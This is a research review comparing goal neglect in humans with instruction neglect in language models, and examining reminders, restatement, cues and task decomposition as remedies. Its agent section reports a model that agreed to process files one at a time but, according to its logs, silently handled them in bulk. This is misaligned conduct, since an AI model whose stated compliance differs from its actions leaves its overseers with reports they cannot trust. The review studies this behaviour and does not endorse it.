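# Reminders, restatement and task decomposition as remedies for neglect in humans and language models

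## What neglect is and what a remedy can supply

Goal neglect is the failure to act on a task requirement that a person has understood, can state and is able to carry out. *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (Duncan, Emslie and colleagues, 1996) used this psychological term for disregarding a requirement that someone has understood and remembered, and remarked that the requirement seems to slip the person's mind. Large language models have a failure that looks much the same. A model may break an instruction that is still in its input and that it follows without trouble when given nothing else to do. This report calls this instruction neglect.

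People who manage human work and people who build software around language models use many of the same remedies for neglect. They repeat the rule, prompt a review, keep a checklist or split the job into parts. This overlap suggests that people and models may share a bottleneck, meaning a limit inside the system that causes the neglect and that a remedy relieves or bypasses. Whether they share one depends on what each remedy does, which depends on what was missing when the person or model neglected the rule.

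### Knowing, being able and not doing

A lapse counts as neglect only when the person knows the requirement and could meet it, but does not.

Alexander Luria, a Soviet neuropsychologist, saw an extreme form of neglect in patients with damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. Baddeley and Duncan retell his account in *The central executive component of working memory*, an early-1990s research report. Patients were told to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" but not raise it. Baddeley and Duncan also describe a patient of Baddeley's who was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet. He began cutting at once, and when someone pointed this out, he agreed that he was not to cut but kept cutting.

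*An Experimental Analysis of the Behavioral Disturbance* (Luria, Pribram and Homskaya, 1964) gives the fullest record of such a case, from bedside tests of a 43-year-old office worker with a large frontal tumour. She raised her hand when told to. The examiners then told her to raise her left hand at the word "one" and her right at "two". When they said "one", she did nothing, though she could correctly say what she should have done for both words. Next they had her practise only the spoken answers, "left" to "one" and "right" to "two", and she did this eight times without a mistake. When they brought the movements back, she often still said the right word but raised the wrong hand or neither. To check that she could take in an instruction at all, they also asked her to find a particular card in rows of two to twelve patterned cards, and she reliably picked the right one however long the row.

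She knew the rule and did not follow it, but it is less clear whether she could have. She could raise her hand on command, but raising it at an agreed signal is a different act. In a similar task, which required her to tap when she saw a cross, she succeeded only for a short while, after the examiners had repeatedly moved her hand through the tap. Her brain was also badly swollen well beyond the frontal lobes. Her case shows how large the gap between knowing a rule and following it can be, but it would be rash to draw conclusions from it about everyday lapses in healthy people.

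Healthy people provide the better test of whether someone who neglects a rule is able to follow it. In letter-monitoring experiments, Baddeley and Duncan found that some adults ignored a rule they could repeat correctly, but began to follow it once the experimenter pointed out their mistakes.

### Other roads to the same error

Suppose a clerk has a standing rule to copy the finance office on any email that quotes a price. One day the clerk sends such an email without copying finance. This error could have any of six causes, which all look the same from the outside.

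| Cause | What happened on Thursday | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | The rule has gone from her memory | She cannot state it |
| Misunderstanding | She thinks "price" means a final invoice, and this was an estimate | She explains the rule wrongly |
| Inability | The mail program rejects the finance address | She fails even when copying finance is her only job |
| Conflict | The customer asked her to keep the figure private | She cites the customer's request |
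| Refusal | She thinks the copies waste time and has stopped sending them | She gives her reason, and a reminder changes nothing |
| Neglect | She was working out a discount and pressed "send" | She states the rule correctly, can follow it, and has no reason to offer |

The three conditions exclude forgetting, misunderstanding and inability, but not conflict or refusal. A clerk who declines to copy finance also knows the rule, could obey it and does not. The definition therefore rests on an unstated assumption that the person has accepted the requirement and has accepted nothing else that conflicts with it. This assumption is fairly safe for laboratory volunteers but often unsafe for language models.

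Forgetting is the hardest of these to exclude in people. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) taught 88 adults two tasks with five rules each and questioned them until every answer was right. They counted a rule as neglected if the person got fewer than a quarter of its trials correct, which happened in 28% of cases. When asked again at the end, people still stated the rule correctly in 65% of the neglected cases, but simple forgetting could explain the other 35%. Experimenters can ask about the rules before or after the task, but asking during it would remind people of them.

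A related idea is the capture error, in which a more practised or more eye-catching action replaces the intended one. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* gives the example of someone who opens a computer to pay the bills, sees the email and starts answering it. A single lapse can be both capture and neglect, since "capture" refers to the action that took over and "neglect" to the one that dropped out.

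Explanations of neglect often draw on prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out an intention at a later moment, such as posting a letter on the way home. This requires both knowing what one meant to do and noticing when the time has come. A person can know they meant to post the letter and still walk past the postbox without noticing that it is time to do so. Instruction neglect is similar enough that *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) applies the concept to language models.

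Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve novel problems. Tests such as Cattell's Culture Fair measure it with puzzles about shapes, each needing a fresh analysis. Crystallised intelligence is the stock of learned knowledge that a vocabulary test measures. *Binet's Error* presents the difference between the two as Duncan's answer to an old puzzle about why frontal patients can keep a normal IQ. Baddeley and Duncan tested three such patients who scored between 126 and 130 on a conventional intelligence test, which averages many kinds of question. They scored 30 points lower on average on the Culture Fair. Among the 88 adults in the 2012 study, Culture Fair scores correlated at .57 with success in using the task rules. The correlation was the same when Duncan and colleagues left out the rules that each person misremembered at the end.

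### How instructions reach a language model

A language model continues text one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of one. At each step, the model computes how likely each possible next piece is, and the software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A 500-word reply takes several hundred steps. The model's context is all the text it can read at a given step.

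A conversation is one such text, with markers that show who wrote what. It usually starts with a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions of whoever runs the service. The user's messages and the model's replies then alternate. Instructions can therefore come from several parties and at several points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training aimed specifically at handling rules that have different levels of authority or that must last across a conversation, which suggests that the model's developers did not expect it to learn either skill without such training.

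In one failure from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 at turn 9 never to recommend a product that costs more than $50, and at turn 17 the model recommended headphones at $349. "Forget" is a loose word for this, because a person has to remember a rule, whereas a model has the rule's exact words available at every step, as long as they are in its context. But each new piece of text depends on everything in the context at once, so an old sentence about $50 may have little influence compared with a fresh request for good headphones.

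Many models now work as agents, which means they run inside a scaffold. A scaffold is software that supplies tools (for reading files or sending messages, for example), carries out the model's requests, puts the results into the context and can insert messages of its own. Programmers often give coding agents their standing rules in files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) includes a test with two such files that contradict each other. A model that breaks a rule in that situation is facing a conflict, though other causes may also contribute. When the text grows too long, the scaffold may cut or summarise the older part, which can remove a rule. This is the closest a model comes to real forgetting, and the obvious remedy is to put the rule back. Inserting the original instructions again later in the context is called re-injection,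 and it is most interesting when those instructions are still in the context.

### Which conditions model studies check

Most researchers who study instruction neglect check ability, by giving the model the rule without the extra load. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, asked models for short computer programs under style rules that they had chosen to be compatible. One rule capped the length of a line. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to it 99% of the time when it stood alone and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97% of the time. With five more rules in force the figures were 20% and 2%. Both models are old by now, but the contrast is about as stark as such contrasts get. (There may be a dull contributor. One of the other rules called for a standard licence notice, and a model that copies out a familiar block of text may copy its long lines with it. That would be something like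 a capture error.)

Without a baseline of this kind, a count of broken rules is weak evidence of neglect. *ComplexIF* (2026) reports that the best of 14 models met every rule on only 48.4% of the tasks that a program could check, and that models also fail single rules. The results in Vasileva (2026), *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, make it possible to separate inability from neglect. Across 15 models and 36 types of rule, models followed a rule about 71% of the time when it was the only one, and about 41% of the time when it was one of eight. The 29% failure rate on single rules looks like inability, so only the further drop of 30 points might be neglect.

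Even that drop is only possible evidence of neglect. Vasileva screened out combinations of rules that no text could satisfy, but a satisfiable set can still be much harder to follow than any one of its rules. One prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy with no letter "e", exactly three paragraphs, no word over eight letters and three compulsory words. A writer who fails at that has not necessarily overlooked any of the rules. The letter-monitoring experiments avoided this problem because the same people later followed all the rules together, a step that model studies seldom include.

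It also matters which ability the baseline measures. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives small models the same input twice, once with the usual instruction and once with an instruction to do a different task. A model that returns the usual answer both times is good at the usual task but has ignored the second instruction. The comparison doesn't show whether the model could have done the different task.

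Few researchers check whether a model knows a rule by asking it to state the rule. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) does. Seven models each drafted research proposals under a brief with five to eight firm constraints, while the user pressed for more novelty or one more component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model to restate the brief in the copy. The answer never entered the original conversation, so the question could not act as a reminder. This avoids the problem psychologists have with timing such questions. Restatements were 97.3% accurate, yet the final proposal stretched or broke a constraint that the model had just restated correctly in between 7.9% (GPT-5.4) and 93.4% (Llama-3.3-70B) of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge for these figures and counted most of the lapses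 as stretches. Every model did worse when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

Kruthof cautions that the restatements show only that the model could read the rule at that moment, not that it had the rule in mind, since the brief was in the context and could simply be copied. Some of the failures may also come from conflicting instructions rather than neglect. A request to "add one more component" may conflict with a limit on budget or scope, and a model that follows the latest request has resolved that conflict, perhaps badly. Kruthof grants that this may explain part of the effect, and points out that the models differed enormously on identical prompts.

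Models also sometimes refuse an instruction outright. In *The Pushback Paradox* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini almost always declined to follow an instruction that would have lowered the payoff, and they gave reasons. A count of broken instructions would not distinguish these refusals from cases where a model had lost track of the instruction.

One case involving agents is harder to classify. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, told models to open a set of files one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions, but its tool-use logs showed that it took a shortcut each time and handled the files in bulk. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose from 0% to about 75%. The model acknowledged the rule, could have followed it, and didn't, so all three conditions seem to hold. But Shin attributes the pattern to training that rewards what a model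 writes and not what it does, and reports 97% compliance on a task where models had to keep an audit trail. A model that habitually takes shortcuts when the slower method isn't rewarded is more like a clerk who has quietly dropped the rule than one who was busy with a discount, so a reminder might do little to change its behavior.

### Six things a remedy can supply

Suppose the clerk's case was one of neglect. Her manager can offer six kinds of help, each of which supplies something different.

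Restatement supplies content. The manager can repeat the rule on Thursday morning or have her say it back. The equivalent for a model is to re-inject the rule or ask the model to write it out before continuing. A person who neglects a rule already has its content by definition, so if restatement works on neglect, it must do more than inform. Perhaps it gives the rule more weight against its competitors. It did not do this for Luria's patient, even though she could recite the rule whenever she was asked.

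A content-free cue gives someone an occasion to recall a rule without stating it. For example, the mail program might pause before each message leaves and show the words "Anything else?", without mentioning finance. If the clerk now adds the copy, she already knew the rule and only needed a prompt to consult it.

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, links a situation to an action, such as "If I type a currency sign, I add finance to the copy line." The currency sign is then meant to prompt the action without any general review. People can form such links from words alone. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* gives the example of a reader told to tap the right foot at every symbol *x*, and notes that most people could do so with no practice. Luria's patient seems to have lacked this link. Asked to lay out draughts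 pieces in the order black, white, white, she failed when the rule was spoken, when she named the colours aloud, and when she had a written sign in front of her. She succeeded when Luria and colleagues wrote the word "black" in black and "white" in white, so that she could copy the colour straight from the sign.

A card beside the keyboard with boxes for recipient, attachment and finance copy is a checklist. It keeps a record outside the sender's head of what the job requires and how much of it is done. An agent can keep the same sort of list in its context.

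Decomposition gives the person or model a smaller problem. The clerk could write all her messages first, including the discounts, and then go through them again doing only the address lines. For a model, the scaffold could pass the finished draft to a fresh context that holds only the draft and the copying rule. The clearest reason for giving each step fewer rules comes from Duncan's notion of a task model, the mental structure of rules and facts that a person builds from instructions. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* summarises the theory as holding that the task model has limited capacity, and that as instructions grow more complex, some of them drop out or get the wrong weight.

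Last, finance can call to say that Thursday's quote never reached them. The sender then learns of the error, which ordinary office email wouldn't reveal, because the message sends normally without the copy. Duncan and colleagues listed weak error feedback among the conditions that bring on neglect, along with novelty and several requirements at once.

These six remedies are rarely used one at a time, partly because anyone who wants the emails copied will try everything easy at once, and partly because the remedies overlap. A manager has to repeat the rule at some moment, so the restatement also acts as a cue. A checklist contains the words of the rule, so reading it restates the rule. Feedback that names the mistake also names the rule. The reminder message in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, for example, gives the constraint again in full, arrives at a chosen point in the conversation,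 asks for an acknowledgement, and tells the model to "resume" compliance, which implies that it had lapsed. Baddeley and Duncan left notes on the table, had people repeat the rule, and questioned some of them after every trial. If behaviour improves after a combination like that, any part of it could be the cause. To find out which, an experimenter has to vary one ingredient and hold the others constant, for instance by interrupting two groups at the same moment and giving one the rule and the other an equally long message about something else.

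## Restating the rule to people

In the letter-monitoring task, pairs of characters flash side by side in the middle of a screen, and the person reads some of them aloud. Baddeley and Duncan wanted a task that would produce goal neglect often enough to study, because earlier researchers had reported it only occasionally and unpredictably in patients. A trial has thirteen pairs, some of letters and some of numbers. Each pair appears for 200 milliseconds, followed by a 200-millisecond blank, so the whole stream lasts under six seconds.

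People get three rules. First, they must read out the letters and ignore the numbers. Second, they must read only from the side given at the start by the words WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT. Third, when a plus or minus sign appears in the centre between the tenth and eleventh pairs, they should watch the right side from then on if it is a plus and the left if it is a minus, which may or may not require switching sides. Two more pairs of letters follow, and the letters people read out from these show which side they are now watching.

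In pilot runs, everyone followed the rules about letters and the starting side. A few people ignored the sign, though all of them could explain what it meant.

Someone who ignores the sign still gets about half the trials right, because half of them require no switch. Baddeley and Duncan therefore scored the trials in sub-blocks of four, two with a switch and two without. To pass a sub-block, a person had to get at least one trial of each kind right. Each block had three sub-blocks, and each session had three blocks.

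### Notes, repetition and questions

Ninety adults aged 29 to 47 took the test in the main experiment. Baddeley and Duncan took several steps to keep them from forgetting the rule. After a practice trial, they asked each person what to do at a plus and at a minus, and if the answer was wrong, they repeated the rule and gave more practice. Two sheets of paper lay on the table throughout, labelled MINUS on the left and PLUS on the right. At the end of the first block, everyone had to state the rule again, and all did so correctly.

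Fifteen of the 90 people had nevertheless failed all three sub-blocks. Fourteen of them stayed on the starting side whatever the sign. Of the other 75 people, 59 passed every sub-block.

So the notes were not enough for the people who most needed them. A person reading aloud from a screen that changes two and a half times a second has little chance to glance at the table. The notes may have helped some of the other 75, but everyone had them, so there was no group without notes for comparison.

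Iveson, Tanida and Saito (2016) also kept a written prompt in view in *Same task rules, different responses*, which used a version of the task with shapes. Some of their 72 students in Kyoto called out circles and stars by their ordinary Japanese names. Others had to say the made-up words "sari" and "kuno", which were written on a sheet in front of them. The rules about sides and signs were the same, but students who used the made-up words neglected the sign more often. All 72 could state the rules before and after the task. They all said they had seen the sign, so they are unlikely to have just missed it.

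Repeating the rule aloud seems to have helped more. All 90 people in Baddeley and Duncan's experiment had just repeated it when block 2 began. For half of them, the experimenter also asked after every trial which sign had appeared, which side they had watched and whether they had performed correctly. Seven of the 15 passed one of the next two sub-blocks and did the rest of the task correctly. The gain was larger among people who were asked the questions, but people who had only repeated the rule also improved. With only seven or eight of the 15 in each half, it is hard to say how much the questions added.

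### Practice or prompting

These seven people might have been slow learners who needed a few more trials. To check this, Baddeley and Duncan calculated a hazard function, which here is the chance that someone who has not yet passed a sub-block will pass the next one. The table shows this chance for three experiments, with head counts derived from the published proportions.

| Sub-block | 90 adults | 41 older adults | 38 adults with a second task |
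|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 60 of 90 (.67) | 15 of 41 (.37) | 14 of 38 (.37) |
| 1b | 14 of 30 (.47) | 6 of 26 (.23) | 12 of 24 (.50) |
| 1c | 1 of 16 (.06) | 3 of 20 (.15) | 4 of 12 (.33) |
| 2a | 6 of 15 (.40) | 5 of 17 (.29) | 3 of 8 (.38) |
| 2b | 1 of 9 (.11) | 1 of 12 (.08) | 3 of 5 (.60) |
| 2c | 0 of 8 (.00) | 0 of 11 (.00) | 2 of 2 (1.00) |
| 3a | 0 of 8 (.00) | 5 of 11 (.45) | |
| 3b | 1 of 8 (.13) | 3 of 6 (.50) | |
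| 3c | 1 of 7 (.14) | 3 of 3 (1.00) | |

Among the 90 adults, the chance of a first pass fell to .06 by the end of block 1, then rose to .40 in the next four trials. If practice were the cure, the chance should have stayed near .06.

The fall alone is weak evidence that anyone's chances of passing changed. Quick learners pass early and drop out of the count, so the pass rate among those left would fall in any mixed group. This doesn't easily explain the rise, because losing the quick learners should have lowered the rate further. Something at the break between the blocks helped, although the rise was only from one person to six.

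The cause of the improvement is less certain. All 90 people repeated the rule at that break, so there is no comparison group that worked straight through. Pausing or talking to the experimenter may have helped too. People could also infer from a question about the plus sign that the experimenter cared about it, which they may not have realized before.

People who passed once hardly ever failed again. In block 1, at most two of the 75 who passed any sub-block failed a later one. Neglect in this task is therefore mostly a failure to start using a rule, and one successful prompt is usually enough. Six of the 90 people never started using the rule.

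### Arrows and error feedback

The next experiment, with 41 adults aged 60 to 70, included a prompt without words. Seventeen of them failed the whole of block 1. In block 2, half the participants again repeated the rule and then answered questions after each trial. The other half saw large arrows appear without warning above and below the sign, pointing towards it. The arrows drew attention to the sign without indicating what it meant. The experimenter did not ask this half about the rule until after block 2, so they were the only people in these experiments who started block 2 without having just restated it.

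Five of the 17 passed the next sub-block, and 11 people were still failing at the end of block 2. The chance of a first pass went up in both halves, but the overall rise, from .15 to .29, was too small to be statistically reliable. This evidence is too weak to rank arrows against words, or to conclude that either did much for this age group.

In block 3, the experimenter pointed out each mistake with the sign and asked the person to try to correct it. Five of the 11 passed the first sub-block, three more passed the second, and the last three passed the third.

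By then these people had completed 24 trials and received another prompt, so their improvement might have built up slowly rather than come from the feedback. The experiment with 38 adults aged 40 to 50 makes this less likely. They did the letter task while also pressing a key whenever a dot appeared above or below the letters, and feedback began in block 2, immediately after they had repeated the rules. All eight people who had failed block 1 passed during block 2. Feedback also worked for the dots. People had missed the early dot in roughly three to seven of the 12 trials on average, depending on whether they heard about the dots before or after the letter task. Everyone could state the dot rule and began to respond once the experimenter mentioned the omissions.

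Error feedback is the strongest remedy in these experiments, and the only one that eventually worked for everyone who received it. It also gives people the most information. The letter task gives no sign of failure, so someone reading fluently from the wrong side has no reason to suspect a mistake. With feedback, they learn that they are failing and hear the neglected rule within seconds of the lapse, along with a request to do better. Nobody was told only that they were wrong, so the experiments can't separate the effect of learning about the failure from the effect of hearing the rule again.

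### Tasks that act as their own reminder

Some tasks keep reminding people of the goal. The best evidence comes from the Stroop task, in which people see the name of a colour and must say the colour of the lettering. In an incongruent trial the word and the lettering differ, so if GREEN appears in blue, the right answer is "blue". When they match, the trial is congruent, and a person who has lapsed into reading the words will still be right.

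In 2003 Kane and Engle varied how often the word and its colour matched in the Stroop task. They also measured working memory capacity, which is how well a person can hold on to information while doing something else. (A common test has people do sums while memorising letters.) Hood and Hutchison (2021) summarise the results in *Providing goal reminders eliminates the relationship between working memory capacity and Stroop*. When the word and colour matched on 75 or 80% of trials, people with low capacity made more errors on the rare mismatched trials than people with high capacity. When most trials were mismatched, the difference was weaker and did not always appear. Kane and Engle proposed that each mismatch reminds people of the task, so when mismatches are rare, people have to keep the goal in mind unaided. They took errors as a sign that the person had lost track of the goal, and slow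 but correct answers as a sign that the person remembered it but was struggling with the competing word.

Another possible explanation is that people learn to trust particular words without ever losing the goal, since the word GREEN usually appears in green in a mostly congruent list. Hutchison tested this in 2011 by keeping constant how often individual words matched their color while changing the rest of the list. Working memory capacity still mattered only in mostly congruent lists, although how often individual words matched their color also had an effect. *Goal neglect links Stroop interference with working memory capacity* (2012) similarly reports that capacity correlated with interference only in a printed version of the task with a high share of congruent trials.

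Preschool children show the effect too. In *Use it or lose it*, Marcovitch, Boseovski and Knapp (2007) had four- and five-year-olds sort cards by a rule. Some cards were redundant, meaning a child could sort them correctly without thinking about the rule. Children neglected the rule more often when 80% of the cards were redundant than when 20% were.

### Saying the goal aloud

Hood and Hutchison later ran the comparison that the letter-monitoring experiments lack. They gave 210 students a Stroop task of 216 trials, 75% of them congruent. One group stopped every 12 trials to say aloud that the goal was to name the colour, not the word. Another group stopped just as often to say a sentence about their course requirement. A control group only had a rest every 60 trials.

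The three groups did equally well on average, but the reminders changed which students made the errors. In the control group, students with lower capacity made more errors (a correlation of −.33), while in the group that repeated the goal there was almost no correlation (.07). If students with low capacity improved while the average stayed the same, those with high capacity must have done slightly worse. The correlation in the group with the irrelevant sentence was in between (−.17) and did not differ reliably from either of the others, so some of the benefit may have come from the interruption.

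Hood, Charbonneau and Hutchison (2022) tried again in *Once established, goal reminders provide long-lasting and cumulative benefits*, with 384 trials and a statement every 24 trials. In their first experiment, 104 students each said the goal on some occasions and an irrelevant sentence on others, in random order. Saying the goal made no reliable difference. In their second, 199 students said either the goal every time or the irrelevant sentence every time. This time the goal group made fewer errors overall, and capacity predicted errors in the irrelevant-sentence group (−.40) but not in the goal group (−.05).

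The paper reports extremely strong evidence for this difference, but its statistical model doesn't allow for individual students differing in how strongly the words interfere with them. A plain comparison of the two correlations puts the difference at about 2.6 standard errors, which is still solid evidence. The second experiment also had no group that simply rested, so the irrelevant sentence might have hurt performance rather than the goal improving it. Hood and colleagues argue against this by pointing to how errors changed over time. Low-capacity students who repeated the goal made fewer and fewer errors over the first few reminders, and after the fourth they did about as well as high-capacity students. The benefit then lasted through all 24 trials between one reminder and the next.

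People needed several reminders in the Stroop task, whereas one was often enough in the letter task. This may be because every letter trial contains a plus or minus sign, so a person who has begun to obey it gets constant practice. But people can answer three in four Stroop trials by reading the word, so they have plenty of time to lose track of the goal.

The failure of the mixed reminders is harder to explain. Hood and colleagues suspect that students who sometimes had to say something pointless stopped paying attention to either sentence. They proposed this after seeing the result, and none of these experiments tested it directly.

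### Talking to oneself

People can also restate a rule silently. Psychologists have looked for this in task switching, where a person alternates between two tasks, such as adding and subtracting down a column of numbers. Changing tasks takes extra time, known as the switch cost. If people keep their place by silently repeating "add, subtract, add", switching should become harder when they can't.

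The usual way to prevent inner speech is articulatory suppression, in which the person repeats an irrelevant word aloud while doing the main task. When Emerson and Miyake (2003) used it in *The role of inner speech in task switching*, switch costs rose dramatically. Any second task might slow people down, so experimenters often add a condition in which people tap instead. Suppression tends to raise switch costs more than tapping does, but the difference can vanish when the page shows which operation comes next. This is what one would expect if people use inner speech to remind themselves of the next operation. *Inner speech as a retrieval aid for task goals* (Miyake, Emerson and colleagues, 2004) examined the same question in a version where a cue picks the task at random on each trial.

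Another approach leaves people free to talk to themselves and measures whether they do. In *Inner speech sustains predictable task switching*, researchers recorded muscle activity at the larynx through electrodes on the skin while adults switched between arithmetic tasks. Inner speech was more common when people had to direct the switching themselves. It was also tied more to the general slowing that comes from handling two tasks than to the moment of switching. People may use it mainly to keep the whole plan in order.

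These studies are fair evidence that adults use self-instruction and do worse without it. They don't show that more self-instruction would cure neglect in someone who already uses as much as they need, and saying the right answer aloud was not enough for Luria's patient.

### Restatement with young children

Among healthy people, three-year-olds are the hardest to help by restating a rule. In the standard card-sorting test, a child sorts pictures by one feature, such as colour, and then by another, such as shape. Many three-year-olds keep using the old rule even when the experimenter repeats the new one before every card. They may also answer correctly when asked where the next card should go. This suggests that they know the new rule but neglect it, although a child can also answer the question by looking at the model cards on the table, without remembering any rule.

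In *When knowledge is not enough*, Towse, Lewis and Knowles (2007) built a goal-neglect task for preschoolers and gave it alongside the card-sorting test and a task that required children to respond with the opposite colour. Neglect depended on how plainly the cue indicated what to do, and children could recover from it. The finding about cues may also apply to adults, since a plus sign has no natural connection with the right-hand side and they have to make that link quickly.

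Reminders can help children as young as three. Hood and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Barker and Munakata had three-year-olds play a game where they had to respond to some signals and hold back at others. Children who were reminded of the goal held back more successfully. In work by Blaye and Chevalier, children benefited more from reminders that described the goal more fully and clearly.

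### How restatement could work

Any account of restatement must distinguish having a rule from acting on it. In 1996 Duncan and colleagues proposed that a set of requirements, ranging from very general to very specific, shapes behaviour in any task. Some of these requirements come from verbal instructions. In their account, a requirement has to be activated before it can affect what the person does. They attribute this activation to the frontal lobes, and five of seven patients with frontal damage failed the first block of the letter task.

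Baddeley and Duncan describe the process as a competition between the many goals a person could pursue at any moment. Events prompt some of these goals, as when someone goes into the kitchen to make breakfast and finds that the cat has let a bird loose. Others are steps towards goals that are already active. Each candidate goal is weighted by its importance, and the one with the most weight wins. An instruction is another event that prompts a goal, and in a laboratory that goal usually has enough weight to win, but in neglect it doesn't.

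*Goal neglect and inhibitory limitations* applies similar reasoning to the Stroop task. Reading is a much stronger habit than naming colours. To overcome it, a person must first set the goal of naming the colour. That goal then drives a supervisory system to boost the weaker routine until it overrides the stronger one. If the goal isn't set, the person reads the word by default.

On this account, repeating the rule gives it more weight in the competition. If the rule wins once, the person acts on it, and practice then builds a routine that needs less support. This would explain why repetition can help without adding information, and why people in the letter task rarely relapsed. The account also fits the link between neglect and fluid intelligence. Among the older adults, neglect of the sign correlated .54 with errors on the Culture Fair test and only .05 with scores on a vocabulary test.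 A Culture Fair puzzle does not state that the answer must match in shape, length and shading, so people have to find these requirements and keep all of them in mind, which an explicit prompt makes easier.

None of these experiments measured activation separately from behaviour, which weakens the account, because any failure to follow a rule can be attributed to low activation. The mixed reminders are also hard for the account to explain, because a student who has just said the goal aloud should have it active, whatever they said 24 trials earlier. Perhaps those students gave the sentence little weight, but then saying a rule is not enough to activate it, and the account has to explain what else is needed.

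People may simply learn from a restatement which rules are priorities. Someone following three rules at speed may drop one because it seems minor, then reconsider when the experimenter asks about it. The Stroop reminders are some evidence against this, because students read them off a screen and knew from the start that naming the colour was the whole point of the task. But repeatedly interrupting the task to have students state the goal also makes clear what the experimenter wants.

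## Restating instructions to language models

Restatement is easier to test on a language model than on a person. An experimenter can give a model the same prompt with and without a reminder, and nothing carries over between the two runs, whereas a person would remember the reminder. The comparison isolates the reminder's effect only if the prompts are otherwise identical. In the most direct experiment on reminders for models, the prompts also differ in another way, which may matter more than the reminder.

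### Formatting rules under load

Mittal started from IFEval, a public collection of prompts whose rules a program can check. Each prompt asks for a short piece of writing that follows a rule, such as an essay about Java written all in capital letters. Mittal picked 15 kinds of rule, with six prompts for each. The rules included bans on commas or particular words, a fixed number of bullet points, a required closing phrase, and an answer in the JSON data format.

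Mittal then appended a second, unrelated task: a trivia question, a multiple-choice exam question, a news article to summarise, or one, three or five arithmetic word problems. Three models answered over 8,000 prompts in total. One of them, o4-mini, is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the rule. The figures in brackets are for a second version of the prompt, which highlighted the rule and ended with a reminder.

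| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 82.2 (93.3) | 83.0 (92.2) | 87.8 (92.2) |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0 (94.8) | 77.4 (92.2) | 86.2 (93.3) |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6 (94.8) | 78.5 (91.5) | 81.9 (90.0) |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1 (95.6) | 84.4 (100.0) | 84.4 (100.0) |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7 (92.6) | 72.2 (100.0) | 70.4 (98.1) |
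| News article | 77.5 (98.4) | 78.9 (100.0) | 86.8 (100.0) |

Mittal reports that compliance falls by 2 to 21 percent under load, though the drops in this table range from 1.1 to 19.5 points. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance. Compliance also doesn't fall steadily as the work increases. DeepSeek and Llama followed the rule more often with three arithmetic problems than with one.

Compliance fell most for rules that applied at the end of the answer. With one arithmetic problem added, compliance with the closing-phrase rule fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and by 17 for each of the other models. No model got worse at avoiding banned words. Mittal explains this in terms of prospective memory. A ban applies to every word the model writes, whereas a closing phrase is due only after hundreds of words about something else. There were only six prompts for each kind of rule, so the broad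 pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

Many of these failures occur because the instruction is ambiguous and the checking program accepts only one reading. One prompt asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great that had to finish with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and also for a summary of a news article. o4-mini finished the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary, so the program failed it. The model could have passed by putting the summary first, but it is at least as natural to apply the rule only to the song, and on that reading the model did what the user wanted.

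Mittal read 187 answers in which a model got the added task right but broke a rule that it followed when nothing was added. Mittal describes four groups, containing 169 of these answers, in which the model followed the rule in one part of the answer but broke it in another. Some of these failures are hard to excuse. For example, DeepSeek was told to use no commas in its response, and it rewrote a sentence without any but then put two in the arithmetic. In other cases, the model may have read the rule more narrowly than the program applied it, which is closer to misunderstanding than to neglect.

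### What the reminder prompt left out

The second version of the prompt began with the words "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and the rule, followed by the added task. It ended with a sentence telling the model to remember all the formatting instructions above. Compliance recovered to between 90 and 100%, which Mittal attributes to the final sentence.

However, this version also left out the original writing task. The first version asked for an article in capital letters and the answer to a trivia question, while the second asked only for the answer, in capitals. The average reply fell from 558 tokens to 248 with a trivia question, and from 629 to 324 with a news article. The capitals rule now clearly applied to the whole reply, so there was no second part in which the models could drop it. The missing writing task also makes it less surprising that compliance was often higher than in the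 baseline with no added task, since the baseline still included the writing.

Mittal acknowledges that the new prompt changed several things at once, including taking the rule out of its original setting, and that the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Isolating the reminder's effect would require giving the models the rule and the added task without the highlighting or closing sentence.

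This also may not count as restatement. The rule appears only once in the prompt. The closing sentence is an instruction to follow the instructions, without repeating them, so it is more like a content-free cue.

### Switching the reminder on and off

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to a fair test. Mittal asked for a short paragraph on a neutral topic that followed one, two, three or five rules, along with zero, one or three arithmetic problems. Every prompt included the writing task, and half also ended with the reminder sentence.

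Averaged over all twelve combinations, the reminder raised the share of answers that kept every rule from 77.0% to 82.8% for o4-mini, from 77.5% to 79.2% for DeepSeek and from 91.7% to 94.2% for Llama. The first experiment's reminder prompt raised compliance by far more, 13 to 18 points on average. Each average here comes from about 120 prompts. The mean gain across the three models is 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 if the prompts are treated as independent, so the reminder may have helped a little or not at all.

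The reminder's effect varied widely across individual combinations of problems and rules, raising scores in some and lowering them in others. With three arithmetic problems, it raised o4-mini's score from 50 to 74% under three rules but lowered it from 95 to 75% under two. Mittal concludes that one general reminder becomes unreliable when there are many rules. That may be so, but each combination had only ten prompts per model, so chance alone would often produce differences this large.

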